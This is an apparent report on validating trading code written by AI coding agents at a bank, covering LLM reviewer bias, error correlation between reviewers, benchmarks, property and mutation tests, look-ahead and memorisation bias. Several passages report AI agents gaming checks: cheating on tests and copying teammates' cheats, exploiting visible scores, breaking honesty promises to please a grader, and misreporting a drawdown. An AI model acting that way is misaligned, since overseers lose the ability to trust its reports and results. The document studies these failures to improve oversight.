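An LLM reviewer may rate its own code too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher even after adjustment for quality, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other LLMs from the same family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every LLM judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even when it did not know who had written them, so hiding the author's name from the reviewer is not enough to prevent this bias.

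Some of this apparent favouritism may reflect real quality, according to research summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). An LLM can also approve its own mistakes without favouring itself. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. If an LLM usually drops stocks with missing prices, it will treat code that drops them as normal.

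*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviewers of an LLM's work, a fresh session of the same LLM and a model from another company. They checked 30 short programs, tutorials and scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In the main comparison, the fresh Claude session found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed the same 65. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. Two other Claude sessions found 37 and 29 errors, for a total of 45 distinct errors, which implies a correlation of about 0.5.

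A mixed pair of reviews found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so part of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the ten programs alone, the Claude reviewer did slightly better overall because it raised fewer false alarms. The correlations are rough because an automatic scorer matched the findings to the planted errors and could credit a reviewer just for naming the right line.

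A poorly matched outside reviewer can make code worse if it is allowed to edit it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had LLMs review and rewrite solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of correct GPT-5.5 programs from 71.6% to 89.7%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own programs raised it to 84.5%. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, the share that were correct fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. A validator should therefore ask the reviewing LLM to list faults rather than correct the program. Otherwise the LLM also becomes a developer whose changes nobody has checked.

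The reviewing LLM should also work apart from the desk's agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that cheating on tests spreads between agents that can see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. The LLMs differed widely, and one followed the rules in every case.

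Vaid studied agents that write code, so it is uncertain whether LLM reviewers would pick up bad habits in the same way. As a precaution, the validator can, with little effort, give the second LLM the specification and the code but withhold the desk's session log and its library of approved strategies until the first review is complete.

### How accurate AI code review is

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives the most relevant detection rates. This 2026 benchmark uses 1,800 proposed changes to real software that introduced bugs which people later confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change into the main program and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Scores had risen steadily over six months of 2026, but the reviewers were weaker on mixed changes and on large ones, and a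 complete 600-line strategy is a large change.

False alarms vary much more between LLMs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a study by Mahmud in which twelve current LLMs reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If the reversal program had 30 functions and three were faulty, the LLM with the lowest false-alarm rate would raise about one false alarm and the LLM with the highest would raise about 16. A person would have to investigate each one.

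More detailed instructions may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that elaborate prompts can make an LLM more likely to criticise correct code. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that existing code-review benchmarks fail to measure precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are real faults, so a bank comparing products should also ask vendors for false-alarm rates.

There is still a good argument that AI reviewers improve on overstretched human teams. The AI reviewer identified 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after merging, all of which had escaped earlier human checks. It identified 79.6% of the bugs that people caught before merging, and the difference between the two rates suggests that people and LLMs make fairly different mistakes. If people had missed 20% to 50% of the bugs, the correlation between human and AI misses would be only about 0.15 to 0.17.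 This is a rough estimate because the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody found.

The alternative to AI review may be no review, because some institutions in ProSight's survey did not validate their lowest-risk models. For a strategy that nobody would otherwise check, even a second look by the same LLM would be an improvement. In the earlier example, it reduces the share of faults missed from 20% to 12%. But the bank may then record the strategy as independently validated and stop looking for the remaining 12%.

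### Human validators by the same standard

People make correlated mistakes too, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and working with AI can make a validator's mistakes more like the LLM's. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first account one reads. The agent's model document is fluent and complete and describes the treatment of missing prices as routine. A validator who reads it first may never think to ask about halted stocks.

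*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. In its *Response to Consultation*, the technology company Certavixx Technologies argued to the FSB that human oversight can decay into routine approval, and that effective challenge disappears when one AI system checks another that shares its models or data. The company promotes its own approach to AI assurance and offered no measurements.

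A human validator might miss a third of the faults, as Oertel and colleagues' participants did in unfamiliar code. If the agent misses 20% and the correlation between their misses is 0.15, about 9% of the faults would be missed by both. If reading the agent's document first raised the correlation to 0.5, that share would rise to 16%, worse than the 12% when the same LLM validates in a fresh session.

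Those are illustrations, because none of the experiments on code comprehension measured how often reviewers pass faulty code after an AI system has approved it. The nearest evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which students who accepted edits automatically showed weak understanding, though a validator has more reason to be suspicious than those students did.

Skill loss would take longer to appear. Shen and Tamkin's AI-assisted learners fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill a validator needs most. A bank that lets junior validators learn the job by reading an LLM's findings may later have nobody who can tell when those findings are wrong. Having each validator review some models without AI would help preserve the skill, but it would slow reviews.

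### Four arrangements for the reversal strategy

The table compares four ways to review the program after the desk's agent has finished with it. It assumes that the agent and each reviewer miss 20% of faults. The correlations are rough estimates based on Song, Kohli and the benchmark of real bugs, and the costs are approximate.

| Reviewer | Cost | Faults that the agent and reviewer both miss | Likely shared errors | Remaining gaps |
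|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same LLM, fresh session | Probably a few dollars and some minutes | About 12% (correlation 0.5) | The same reading of a vague request, the same default formulas, the same edge cases | It may favour its own work. |
| LLM from another company | Similar, plus a second vendor contract | 9% to 10% (0.3 to 0.4) | Mistakes common in public code, gaps in the specification | False alarms, and little knowledge of the bank's own markets and systems |
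| Human without AI | Probably several days of an expert's time | 6% to 7% (about 0.15), or 9% if the human misses a third | Parts of the problem that are hard for everyone | Fatigue and limited time |
| Human with a different LLM | The expert's time, plus a few dollars | Lower than for the human alone, if the human reviews first | Faults that are hard for both people and LLMs | Anchoring on the LLM's findings, and time lost to false alarms |

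Xiang and colleagues report that writing a solution and reviewing it with LLMs cost at most 44 cents per problem and took about two minutes, although their problems were much shorter than a trading strategy. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to reuse the desk's LLM for the review. A bank may have better reasons, such as a security policy that allows only one vendor to receive its code.

An LLM cannot be the validator in any of these arrangements, even if it finds every fault, because effective challenge requires a person who is accountable for the review and has the authority to block the strategy.

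For the reversal strategy, the best choice is a human validator who uses a different LLM. The order of work matters more than the choice of vendor. The validator should first read the developer's specification and the code, and list any faults and doubts. The second LLM then does the same in a clean session, and the validator investigates each point on which the two lists differ. The validator should read the agent's model document only after that. If neither list mentions a part of the code, the validator should not treat that as proof that the part is sound, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong.

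The specification can still mislead both reviewers. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous passage in the text that every agent received. If the developer's specification doesn't mention trading halts, the human and the second LLM may both accept code that doesn't handle them. The validator therefore needs to check the specification for omissions, as well as check that the code follows it.

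The bank can measure the correlation itself instead of relying on published figures, by planting 50 known faults in copies of old strategies and having both the desk's LLM and a candidate reviewer look for them. If each misses ten, the expected number of joint misses is two if their mistakes are independent and six if the correlation is 0.5. Fifty faults give only a rough estimate, and people should plant at least some of them, because an LLM may choose faults that LLMs find easy. The bank can use the same test to see whether a human validator does worse after reading the agent's document. It should repeat the test whenever either vendor releases a new LLM, and check which LLM runs inside any validation software it buys, since a product with a different name may use the same one as the desk.

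## Checking that the code does what the specification says

According to the agent's model document, the reversal program has a volatility cap. Every day the program estimates σ, the annualized standard deviation of the returns that its target positions would have earned over the past 60 trading days. When σ is above 12%, it multiplies every position by 12%/σ. At a σ of 18%, it should cut $10 million of positions to about $6.7 million. The accountable developer agreed with the cap and included it in the specification.

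The code calculates the multiplier, but the lines that send the orders use the original positions, so the cap never affects a trade. Nothing crashes, and all the agent's tests pass.

### Process verification

Process verification should find faults like this one. The OCC (2011) called for quality and change controls strict enough to ensure that a model's code is correct, that only approved people can alter it, and that a log records every change. Process verification also covers the model's input data and the reports it produces.

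SR 26-2 is vaguer because the Federal Reserve and OCC no longer name process verification as part of validation, although they still expect validators to find errors and assess how developers built and tested a model. In Britain, the PRA asks firms to verify that code is "accurate, controlled and auditable". It makes model users, owners and validators share this responsibility, so the head of the equities desk, who owns the reversal strategy, cannot leave all the work to the validator.

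The check matters more when an agent wrote the code. A programmer typing a formula compares it with what they meant and catches some slips before running anything. Programmers, too, forget to use values they have calculated, but writing the code gives them at least one chance to notice. No person has compared the agent's 600 lines with what the code was meant to do until the developer or the validator reads them.

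### How often trading code departs from the request

Wang, Wang and He (2026) provide the closest measurement in *MintEval*. They assembled 800 trading strategies from standard parts such as signals, sizing rules and stop-losses, and each strategy had a reference program. An LLM rewrote each strategy as a trader's informal message, and the LLM under test had to turn the message back into code. They then ran the generated and reference programs on the same two years of bitcoin prices and compared their positions every 15 minutes, ignoring times when neither program held or called for a position.

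On a subset of 200 strategies, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 57.5% exactly. Its programs for another 27.5% ran without errors but differed from the reference more than 10% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper LLM, the figures were 8.5% and 71%. One fault closely resembles the unapplied cap. A stop-loss should close a trade once the price has moved a set distance from where the trade began, but some programs measured the distance from the latest price at every step, so the stop kept moving away as the price approached it.

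In a second version of the test, four weaker LLMs picked the strategy's parts from a menu before writing the code. Even when an LLM had identified every part correctly, 79.2% of the programs that ran differed from the reference more than 10% of the time, so misunderstanding the request was not the main cause. An agent's accurate summary of a strategy is therefore poor evidence that its code implements the strategy.

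Wang and colleagues gave each LLM only one attempt, and some mismatches may come from ambiguous messages. A coding agent that can run and repair its work should do better. *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 400 strategy descriptions, most of them from online forums. The best LLMs succeeded on 70% to 76% of tasks on the first attempt, and on 95% to 98% when they could use error messages and try up to ten times.

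However, the final check in that benchmark was an LLM that read the code and judged whether it matched the description. Wang and colleagues gave the same judge the 200 programs by Opus 5.5, and it approved every one, including the 55 that behaved wrongly. It did reject all seven programs that they had deliberately paired with the wrong strategy, so it could recognize a different strategy but missed faulty versions of the right one. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which is now old, so a current LLM might notice more.

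Repair also seems to be better at fixing crashes than at making the code match the description. Across all the LLMs that Khoroshilov and colleagues tested, the judge rejected 2.7% of first attempts for not matching the description, and 5.6% of the final results after repair. Some programs that had crashed at first ran far enough after repair for the judge to see that they implemented the wrong strategy.

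*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents in a setting closer to a bank's. The agents worked for a simulated investor, played by an LLM, who had a strategy in mind but gave details only when asked. The agents had to find the data and build the backtest themselves. In 120 sessions, they delivered the investor's strategy 25 times and never delivered trades that reproduced the returns they reported. The investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but all 35 results failed at least one check by a program. LLM judges alone would have accepted 17 of those results.

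In one of those sessions, the investor asked for short-term reversal, but the agent, Kimi Code, delivered a strategy that ranked stocks by their gains over the past 21 days. The agent reported a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 18.96%, but its own record of the account's value showed a fall of 21.91%, past the 20% at which the investor wanted to stop trading.

The headline failure rate is probably too high, because a five-minute limit cut off 70% of the agents' turns and almost every session failed two very strict checks. But 33 of the 35 accepted results had a more basic problem: the wrong strategy, data or trades from the wrong dates, or no way to rebuild the returns. Other tests of trading code also found missing constraints. *Market-Bench* (2025) describes backtests that ran but ignored the money available, and *QuantEval* (2026) lists missing execution constraints among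 the common failures.

### Code that passes its tests

Studies of other software have larger samples, and they show that incorrect code can pass tests even when people wrote the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports a study of three AI systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests were incorrect.

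Project maintainers reject far more than that. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had adopted. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else. The newest LLM in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

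Newer LLMs may do better, but Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that even the most capable ones struggled on its harder benchmark, built with more than 20 maintainers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a patch scores zero on the benchmark if it fails any criterion that would block its adoption, however good the rest is. This scoring rule would suit a validator, who should count an unapplied risk limit as a blocking fault.

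*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, citing SWE-bench scores that rose from under 2% to more than 70% by late 2025. The improvement is real, but the scores count patches that pass the tests, so they do not show whether people still need to check for faults that the tests miss.

Code can pass its tests and still contain security flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems to repair code and confirmed 170 silent failures, about 17%, that left the code insecure. Passing tests and review by an LLM were not enough to detect them. A trading program with such a flaw could, for example, write an exchange password to a log file that the whole desk can read.

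### Why the agent's own tests prove little

A test reflects what its author thinks the program should do. If the agent thought the cap was finished once it had calculated the multiplier, it would have tested only the multiplier, by checking that an input of 18% gives two-thirds. That test would pass because the code and the test contain the same misunderstanding. When an agent can edit both, a pass may show only that it made them agree.

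Even tests written by people are a poor substitute for a specification. Programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, and these tests do not always match the problem description.

Agents also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with some tests they could see and others they could not. The agents almost always passed the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, which combined several features, and the gap grew with task complexity. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), agents exploited a visible score in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30%. Twelve of the 13 agents did so at least once, and the more capable agents did so more often.

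One explanation is how companies train LLMs. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the LLM's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, an LLM that does what they intended behaves the same as one that does what it predicts the grader will reward, so training doesn't favor either one.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what an LLM believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents that described the grader's preferences in opposite ways. A late version broke a promise of honesty to complete a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when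 they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader therefore grew during this run, which included no safety training. Commercial products do receive safety training, so the percentages do not carry over to a bank's agent.

An ordinary slip is enough to explain the unapplied cap. But a developer who tells an agent to continue until the tests pass, or asks it for the highest Sharpe ratio, has set up a grader. The validator should therefore write new tests from the specification and keep them where the desk's agent cannot read them.

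### Reading the code and recalculating a few days

The validator can begin by numbering the rules in the specification and marking the lines of code that carry out each one. They then ask which rule, if any, each remaining line serves. These two checks reveal rules that the agent left out and assumptions that it added, such as dropping stocks with missing prices.

The validator has to find the code for each rule and also trace each quantity from where the code calculates it to the orders that depend on it, because the cap has several lines of code and still does nothing. Ordinary programming tools can help by listing values that a program calculates and never uses, but they would miss the multiplier if the agent's code also wrote it to a log. Security scanners are also worth running at this stage, on every file the agent produced and not only the main program.

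Readers are weakest on faults that develop over time, like the stop-loss that keeps moving. They also simply overlook things, especially in unfamiliar code.

Recalculating a few days by hand depends less on the validator's attention than reading the code does. The validator takes the day's raw prices from a source other than the program's own data files, works out the signals, positions and orders in a spreadsheet, and compares them with the program's output. If the code ignores a two-for-one share split, the comparison will show a false 50% loss. It will also expose an average over the wrong stocks or a return measured from the wrong date. *Backtrader-Bench* (2026) warns that a single misused parameter can produce a plausible but wrong record of profits, and such an error is often easier to see in one day's figures than in the code.

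Checking five days can cover many situations if the validator picks four unusual days and an ordinary one for comparison. The unusual days should include a stock split, a trading halt, a change in the list of eligible stocks, and the most turbulent day in the data. The check will miss any fault that appears only in other circumstances. The validator also needs the program's trade log and prices, which an agent may not supply. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the trade log, the prices or both were missing from 29 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor.

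### Properties and planted faults

An ordinary test gives the program one input and checks one answer. A property test states a rule that must hold for every input, and software then generates thousands of random inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the reversal strategy, the rules could include these:

- No position exceeds the limit for a single stock.
- The program sends no order for a stock whose price is missing.
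- Purchases and short sales are equal, apart from the rounding to whole shares.
- Doubling every price in the history leaves each stock's share of the money unchanged.

Testing the third rule would expose the imbalance between purchases and short sales that a trading halt can cause. Nobody has to think of a halt on that particular day, as long as the generator sometimes removes a price. Property tests find forbidden behaviour, but they can miss a wrong strategy that breaks no rule. For example, a program that mistakenly bought last week's winners and sold the losers would satisfy all four rules.

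The generated prices must also be extreme enough to trigger the cap. If the validator triples every stock's daily returns in a copy of the data, the signals roughly triple, and dividing them by their total leaves the positions almost unchanged. But the estimated volatility also roughly triples, so the cap should now reduce the positions on most days.

A validator can use mutation testing to find out whether a set of tests would detect faults in the code. Software makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as turning a minus into a plus or deleting a line, and runs the tests. It repeats this for every line. With 1,000 changes and tests that take 20 seconds, the computer needs about five and a half hours. If the tests still pass after a change, either they do not check what the changed line does or the change makes no difference to how the program behaves. A person has to work out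 which is the case.

With little effort, a validator can use mutation testing to judge the agent's own test suite before deciding how much of it to keep. The method cannot reveal a rule that the agent never implemented, because there is no line of code to change. Functional tests can also miss a violated requirement, as *SWE-Gate* (2026) illustrates. Each of its tasks contains a planted defect, a written engineering requirement, and a sample repair that passes the functional test but violates the requirement. The benchmark therefore tests the requirement separately, and a validator should likewise write at least one test for every limit in the specification.

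### Rebuilding the strategy and comparing

A second program, built separately, provides an expected answer for every day in the data. To test the code, the validator needs a program built from the developer's specification, by a person or a different LLM. In the earlier exercise, a colleague rebuilt the strategy from the model document instead, because the aim was to test that document. The PRA includes alternative implementations of the same theory among the "challenger models" it wants developers to test their work against.

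Here too, the validator should compare positions instead of profits, because two errors can cancel out in the profit, and an error that happens to make money still departs from the specification. Each day's comparison should also start from the same holdings on both sides, or one early mismatch will cause mismatches on all the later days.

Of all the tests that run the program, this one catches the widest range of faults. It reveals any difference between the code and the specification that changes a position on a day in the comparison, unless both programs share the mistake. It can't detect a mistake in the specification itself. The OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank a false degree of comfort.

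Suppose that the validator compares 300 days chosen at random and finds no mismatch. If the programs disagree on a fraction p of all days, the chance that 300 random days all match is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest mismatch rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The validator can therefore be 95% confident that the mismatch rate is below about 1%, or two to three trading days a year. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of matching days, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 matching days, or twelve years of trading.

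The bound applies only to days like those in the sample. Suppose the cap should have reduced positions on 40 of the 1,260 days in the five-year backtest, all in the second year. A random sample of 300 days from the whole period has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of missing all 40. But if the validator draws the 300 days from the last two years because those data are cleaner, every day will match. The 1% bound then holds for calm markets but not for the days when the cap matters. The validator can avoid this by testing all the high-volatility days separately, and by adding the tripled returns if the history contains too few of them.

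### Proving a property by machine

Sampling always leaves some days untested. A formal proof covers every possible input, because it derives the property from the program by logical steps that another program checks. For the cap, the argument is short. Let k be the multiplier, the smaller of 1 and 12%/σ. If σ is at most 12%, then k is 1 and the estimated volatility stays at σ. If σ is greater than 12%, the new volatility is

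σ × 12%/σ = 12%

In both cases the volatility is at most 12%, whatever the prices were. To write even this small proof, the developer has to settle details that the specification omitted. When the program holds nothing, σ is zero and the division fails. Rounding to whole shares can push the volatility slightly over 12%, so the developer must decide how much excess is acceptable.

A coding agent can write the proof, since the checker rejects an invalid step regardless of who wrote it. A person has to read the statement that the agent proved and check that it is about the orders the program sends. A proof that the multiplier brings the volatility down to 12% would be valid even though the program still trades without a cap.

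Even after a proof that the code meets its specification, the bank still has to check whether the specification is right. Suppose markets have been calm for 60 days and then crash. The estimate σ is still low on the first morning, so a correctly applied cap lets the program keep its full positions. The bank loses money even though the proof is valid, because the developer specified a limit on estimated volatility and nobody can prove that the estimate will be right. The proof also assumes that the data feed and the programming language work as described.

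Proofs are most practical for small pieces of code with simple, important rules. Few proof tools handle ordinary Python well, so a bank might move its position limits into a short, separate program that every order must pass through, and prove the properties of that program alone.

### Which checks find the missing cap

Each of the six checks can find the fault, but can also miss it if done carelessly. The costs below are rough estimates for a 600-line program.

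| Check | Finds the fault if | Misses it if | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The reader follows the multiplier and sees that no order uses it. | The reader sees the calculation and ticks off the rule. | About a day |
| Recalculation by hand | One of the days has a σ above 12%. At 18%, the spreadsheet shows $6.7 million and the program $10 million. | All the days are calm. | An hour or two per day checked |
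| Property tests | The test measures the volatility of the final orders on turbulent prices. | The test examines only the multiplier. | Half a day, mostly to think of the rules |
| Planted faults | Changing 12% to 120% alters no order in the backtest. | A test of the multiplier detects the change, so the tests look thorough. | A night of computing and a day of review |
| Rebuilding | The comparison includes the 40 turbulent days. | It covers only calm days, or only total profit. | Several days by hand, perhaps an afternoon with an LLM |
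| Proof | The statement is about the orders, so the proof fails. | The statement is about the multiplier. | Days to weeks of a specialist's time |

Most of the failures come from checking the multiplier instead of the orders, or from looking only at calm days. For a $10 million strategy, the bank could reasonably skip the proof. Reading the code, checking five well-chosen days and running a handful of property tests would take the validator about three days and would probably find this fault more than once. Rebuilding the code is worth the extra time when the strategy is larger or has rules that depend on its own past trades, such as a stop-loss.

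The repair takes one line, but it changes the strategy's past results as well as its future ones. The agent's backtest ran the same faulty code, so the Sharpe ratio of 1.4 was measured without a working cap. The fault may even have helped this version get selected from the 1,000 variants the agent searched. If the strategy earned unusually good returns for its risk in turbulent weeks, a working cap would have lowered its Sharpe ratio.

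## Testing whether the backtest is evidence

Suppose the developer repairs the volatility cap and the reversal program still shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.4 over the past five years. The code now follows the specification. The validator must then decide whether that ratio is a reason to expect profits.

Outcomes analysis tests whether the backtest is evidence by comparing the strategy's signals and positions with the returns the stocks later earned. SR 26-2 describes it as helpful for evaluating the quality of expert judgment when a model relies heavily on that judgment. Here the agent supplied most of the judgment, and it chose among 1,000 variants by their results over all five years. The bank therefore doesn't yet have a back-test as the 2011 guidance strictly defines it, because that requires data the developers had not used.

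The ratio could be too high because the code trades at prices it could not have obtained, the LLM's training data showed how the period turned out, or the agent kept the luckiest of its variants.

### A trade at a price that has already passed

Look-ahead is the use in a backtest of information that was not available at the simulated time. The reversal program has a common form of it. Its signal depends on the day's closing price, and the simulated trade takes place at that same close. These are the relevant lines, with Monday as the day of the signal:

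| Code | Meaning | Earliest time it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| `ret5 = close / close.shift(5) - 1` | Each stock's return over the five trading days to Monday's close | Just after 4:00 pm on Monday |
| `signal = -(ret5 - average)` | The reversal signal | Just after 4:00 pm on Monday |
| `position = 10e6 * signal / total` | Dollar positions | Just after 4:00 pm on Monday |
| `profit = position.shift(1) * daily_return` | Monday's positions earn the return from Monday's close to Tuesday's close | Only if the bank already held the shares at 4:00 pm on Monday |

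The shift in the last line only matches Monday's positions with Tuesday's return, which starts at Monday's close, so it adds no delay between calculating the positions and trading. To earn that return, the bank would have to buy at Monday's close, but the program can't calculate what to buy until that price is known.

Reversal strategies benefit more than most from this error, because a backtest that trades at the recorded close can also count the bid-ask spread as profit. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026), a study of simulated trading, notes that many evaluations of LLM traders assume that orders fill completely at the observed close, without discussing that choice.

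The validator can test for the error by changing `shift(1)` to `shift(2)` in the last line, so that Monday's positions start to earn at Tuesday's close. If the data include opening prices, a trade at Tuesday's open is closer to what the desk would do. Suppose the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.5. Some of the lost profit may have been real, because prices can recover overnight, but the bank could not have earned it with this program. The delayed result is therefore the one to use, unless the developer rewrites the program to calculate its signals before the market closes.

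Other kinds of look-ahead need other tests. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system for improving LLM-written trading signals. The system changes all the data after a chosen date and recalculates the signals up to that date. If any of them change, the code has used later data. The system also cuts the data off at several dates to check whether the signals depend on the length of the history. The reversal program would pass both tests because Monday's signal uses no price later than Monday's. It would also pass the automatic scan in *SysTradeBench*, which looks for backward shifts and similar patterns in the code. The fault is in the price of the trade, so the validator has to check the signal and the trade separately.

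Look-ahead can also get past a reviewer. In *AQuA* (2026), a system of agents that research trading strategies, an agent proposed a signal that divided the volume traded so far that day by the whole day's volume, which isn't known until trading ends. The description sounded as if the signal used only past data, and a second LLM checking for look-ahead approved it. A manual audit found the fault, and the developers stopped letting agents write signal code freely. LLM reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) gives an example in which an LLM found a planted leak and then wrongly flagged the clean version of the same strategy.

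How often agents make such errors varies. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) checked 3,897 candidate strategies written by agents and found 210 that used the day's closing price to decide at the open whether a stock could trade. All 210 came from one of the tested set-ups. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where agents built their own backtests, 63 of 120 sessions passed a check that every trade was dated after its signal. Some of the other 57 failed only because they delivered nothing to check.

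The validator should look for these errors before doing any statistics. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the years used for design and 51.5 in the held-back later years, and it got a perfect score on a statistical correction for luck. Held-back data cannot expose this kind of leak, because the code uses future data in those years too. Ratios that high are suspicious, but a leak that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1.4 produces a believable result.

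### What the LLM remembers about the test period

A program can read its data in the right order and still benefit from knowledge of the future, because the LLM that wrote it learned from text about the test period. That text includes news, price tables and research on which strategies worked.

LLMs have memorized a good deal of market history. In 2025 Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked an LLM for past values of economic and financial variables. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that it often gave the exact figure for dates before its training cutoff, when its training text ends, and that telling it to ignore later information did not stop this. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that it recalled none of the values from after the cutoff. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues asked three LLMs 2,000 questions about markets between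 January 2022 and June 2023, such as a stock's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% to 93% across question types.

The same researchers tested whether such knowledge inflates trading results. They ran five trading agents on Nasdaq-100 stocks, all using GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second half of 2024 than in the second and third quarters of 2021, although the market rose by about 13% or 14% in both periods.

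In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested newer LLMs on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted whether the stock would beat the market for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 0.326% per announcement before its cutoff when Wang gave it the company's name, but 0.014% when Wang hid the name and dates. After the cutoff, the agent lost 0.255% per announcement when given the name. For the three other LLMs in this comparison, providing the name made little difference.

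Results from before and after a training cutoff come from different markets, so memory may not explain the whole gap between them. *DatedGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing LLMs whose training text stopped before the test period with similar ones trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one LLM, from 3.37 to 3.52 for another and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a third, but a fourth family showed no gain. Memory therefore does inflate results, but often by much less than the halving found by Li and colleagues would suggest.

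### When memory affects fixed code

In those experiments an LLM made or informed each trading decision. The finished reversal program contains only arithmetic, with no memory of which companies collapsed or when. If it called an LLM while trading, the findings would apply to it directly, and any backtest on data from before the LLM's training cutoff would be suspect.

Once the code is fixed, the LLM's memory can affect the backtest only through the choices the agent made while writing the code. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) shows that memory can affect such choices. Jia gave LLMs monthly US economic data from 2005 onwards and asked for eight trading hypotheses at a time. In all six of the 2026 LLMs tested, adding the date made the hypotheses for crisis months more pessimistic relative to those for calm months. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism followed the false date. An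 agent that knows its backtest covers 2022 could likewise propose a rule that suits 2022 because it remembers that year.

Some of these choices are easy to spot, such as a rule that stops trading in certain months, but others are harder to notice. If the agent lists 200 large companies from memory, it will tend to pick those that are large today and leave out the ones that shrank or failed during the test period. It may also choose a one-week look-back because its training data includes many papers in which one week worked. Researchers tried many other rules that failed and never wrote about them, so the training data in effect adds trials that no run log contains.

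A human developer has also read some of the same papers and remembers 2022. Memory has much more room to influence a program with dozens of thresholds than a short formula, where choosing between one week and two is a single decision.

Li and colleagues also tested LLM-written code, which still made the same decision in 62% of cases for Apple and 67% for Tesla after they altered the market data. They concluded that having an LLM write code does not by itself remove the effect of memory. These results are weak evidence about fixed rules, however, because a program that buys whenever the price is below its average will often make the same decision after the news changes without relying on memory.

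### The best of 1,000 worthless strategies

Suppose a strategy is worthless, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Its ratio measured over five years will still differ from zero by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. If an agent tests many such strategies and reports the one with the highest measured ratio, that ratio will almost certainly be positive.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published an approximation in 2014 for how high it will be. For N independent worthless strategies, with s as the standard deviation of their measured Sharpe ratios:

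expected best ≈ s × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 1,000, the two z values are 3.09 and 3.38, so the bracketed term is 3.26. Multiplying by 0.447 gives 1.46. The same calculation gives 0.70 for ten strategies and 1.02 for fifty.

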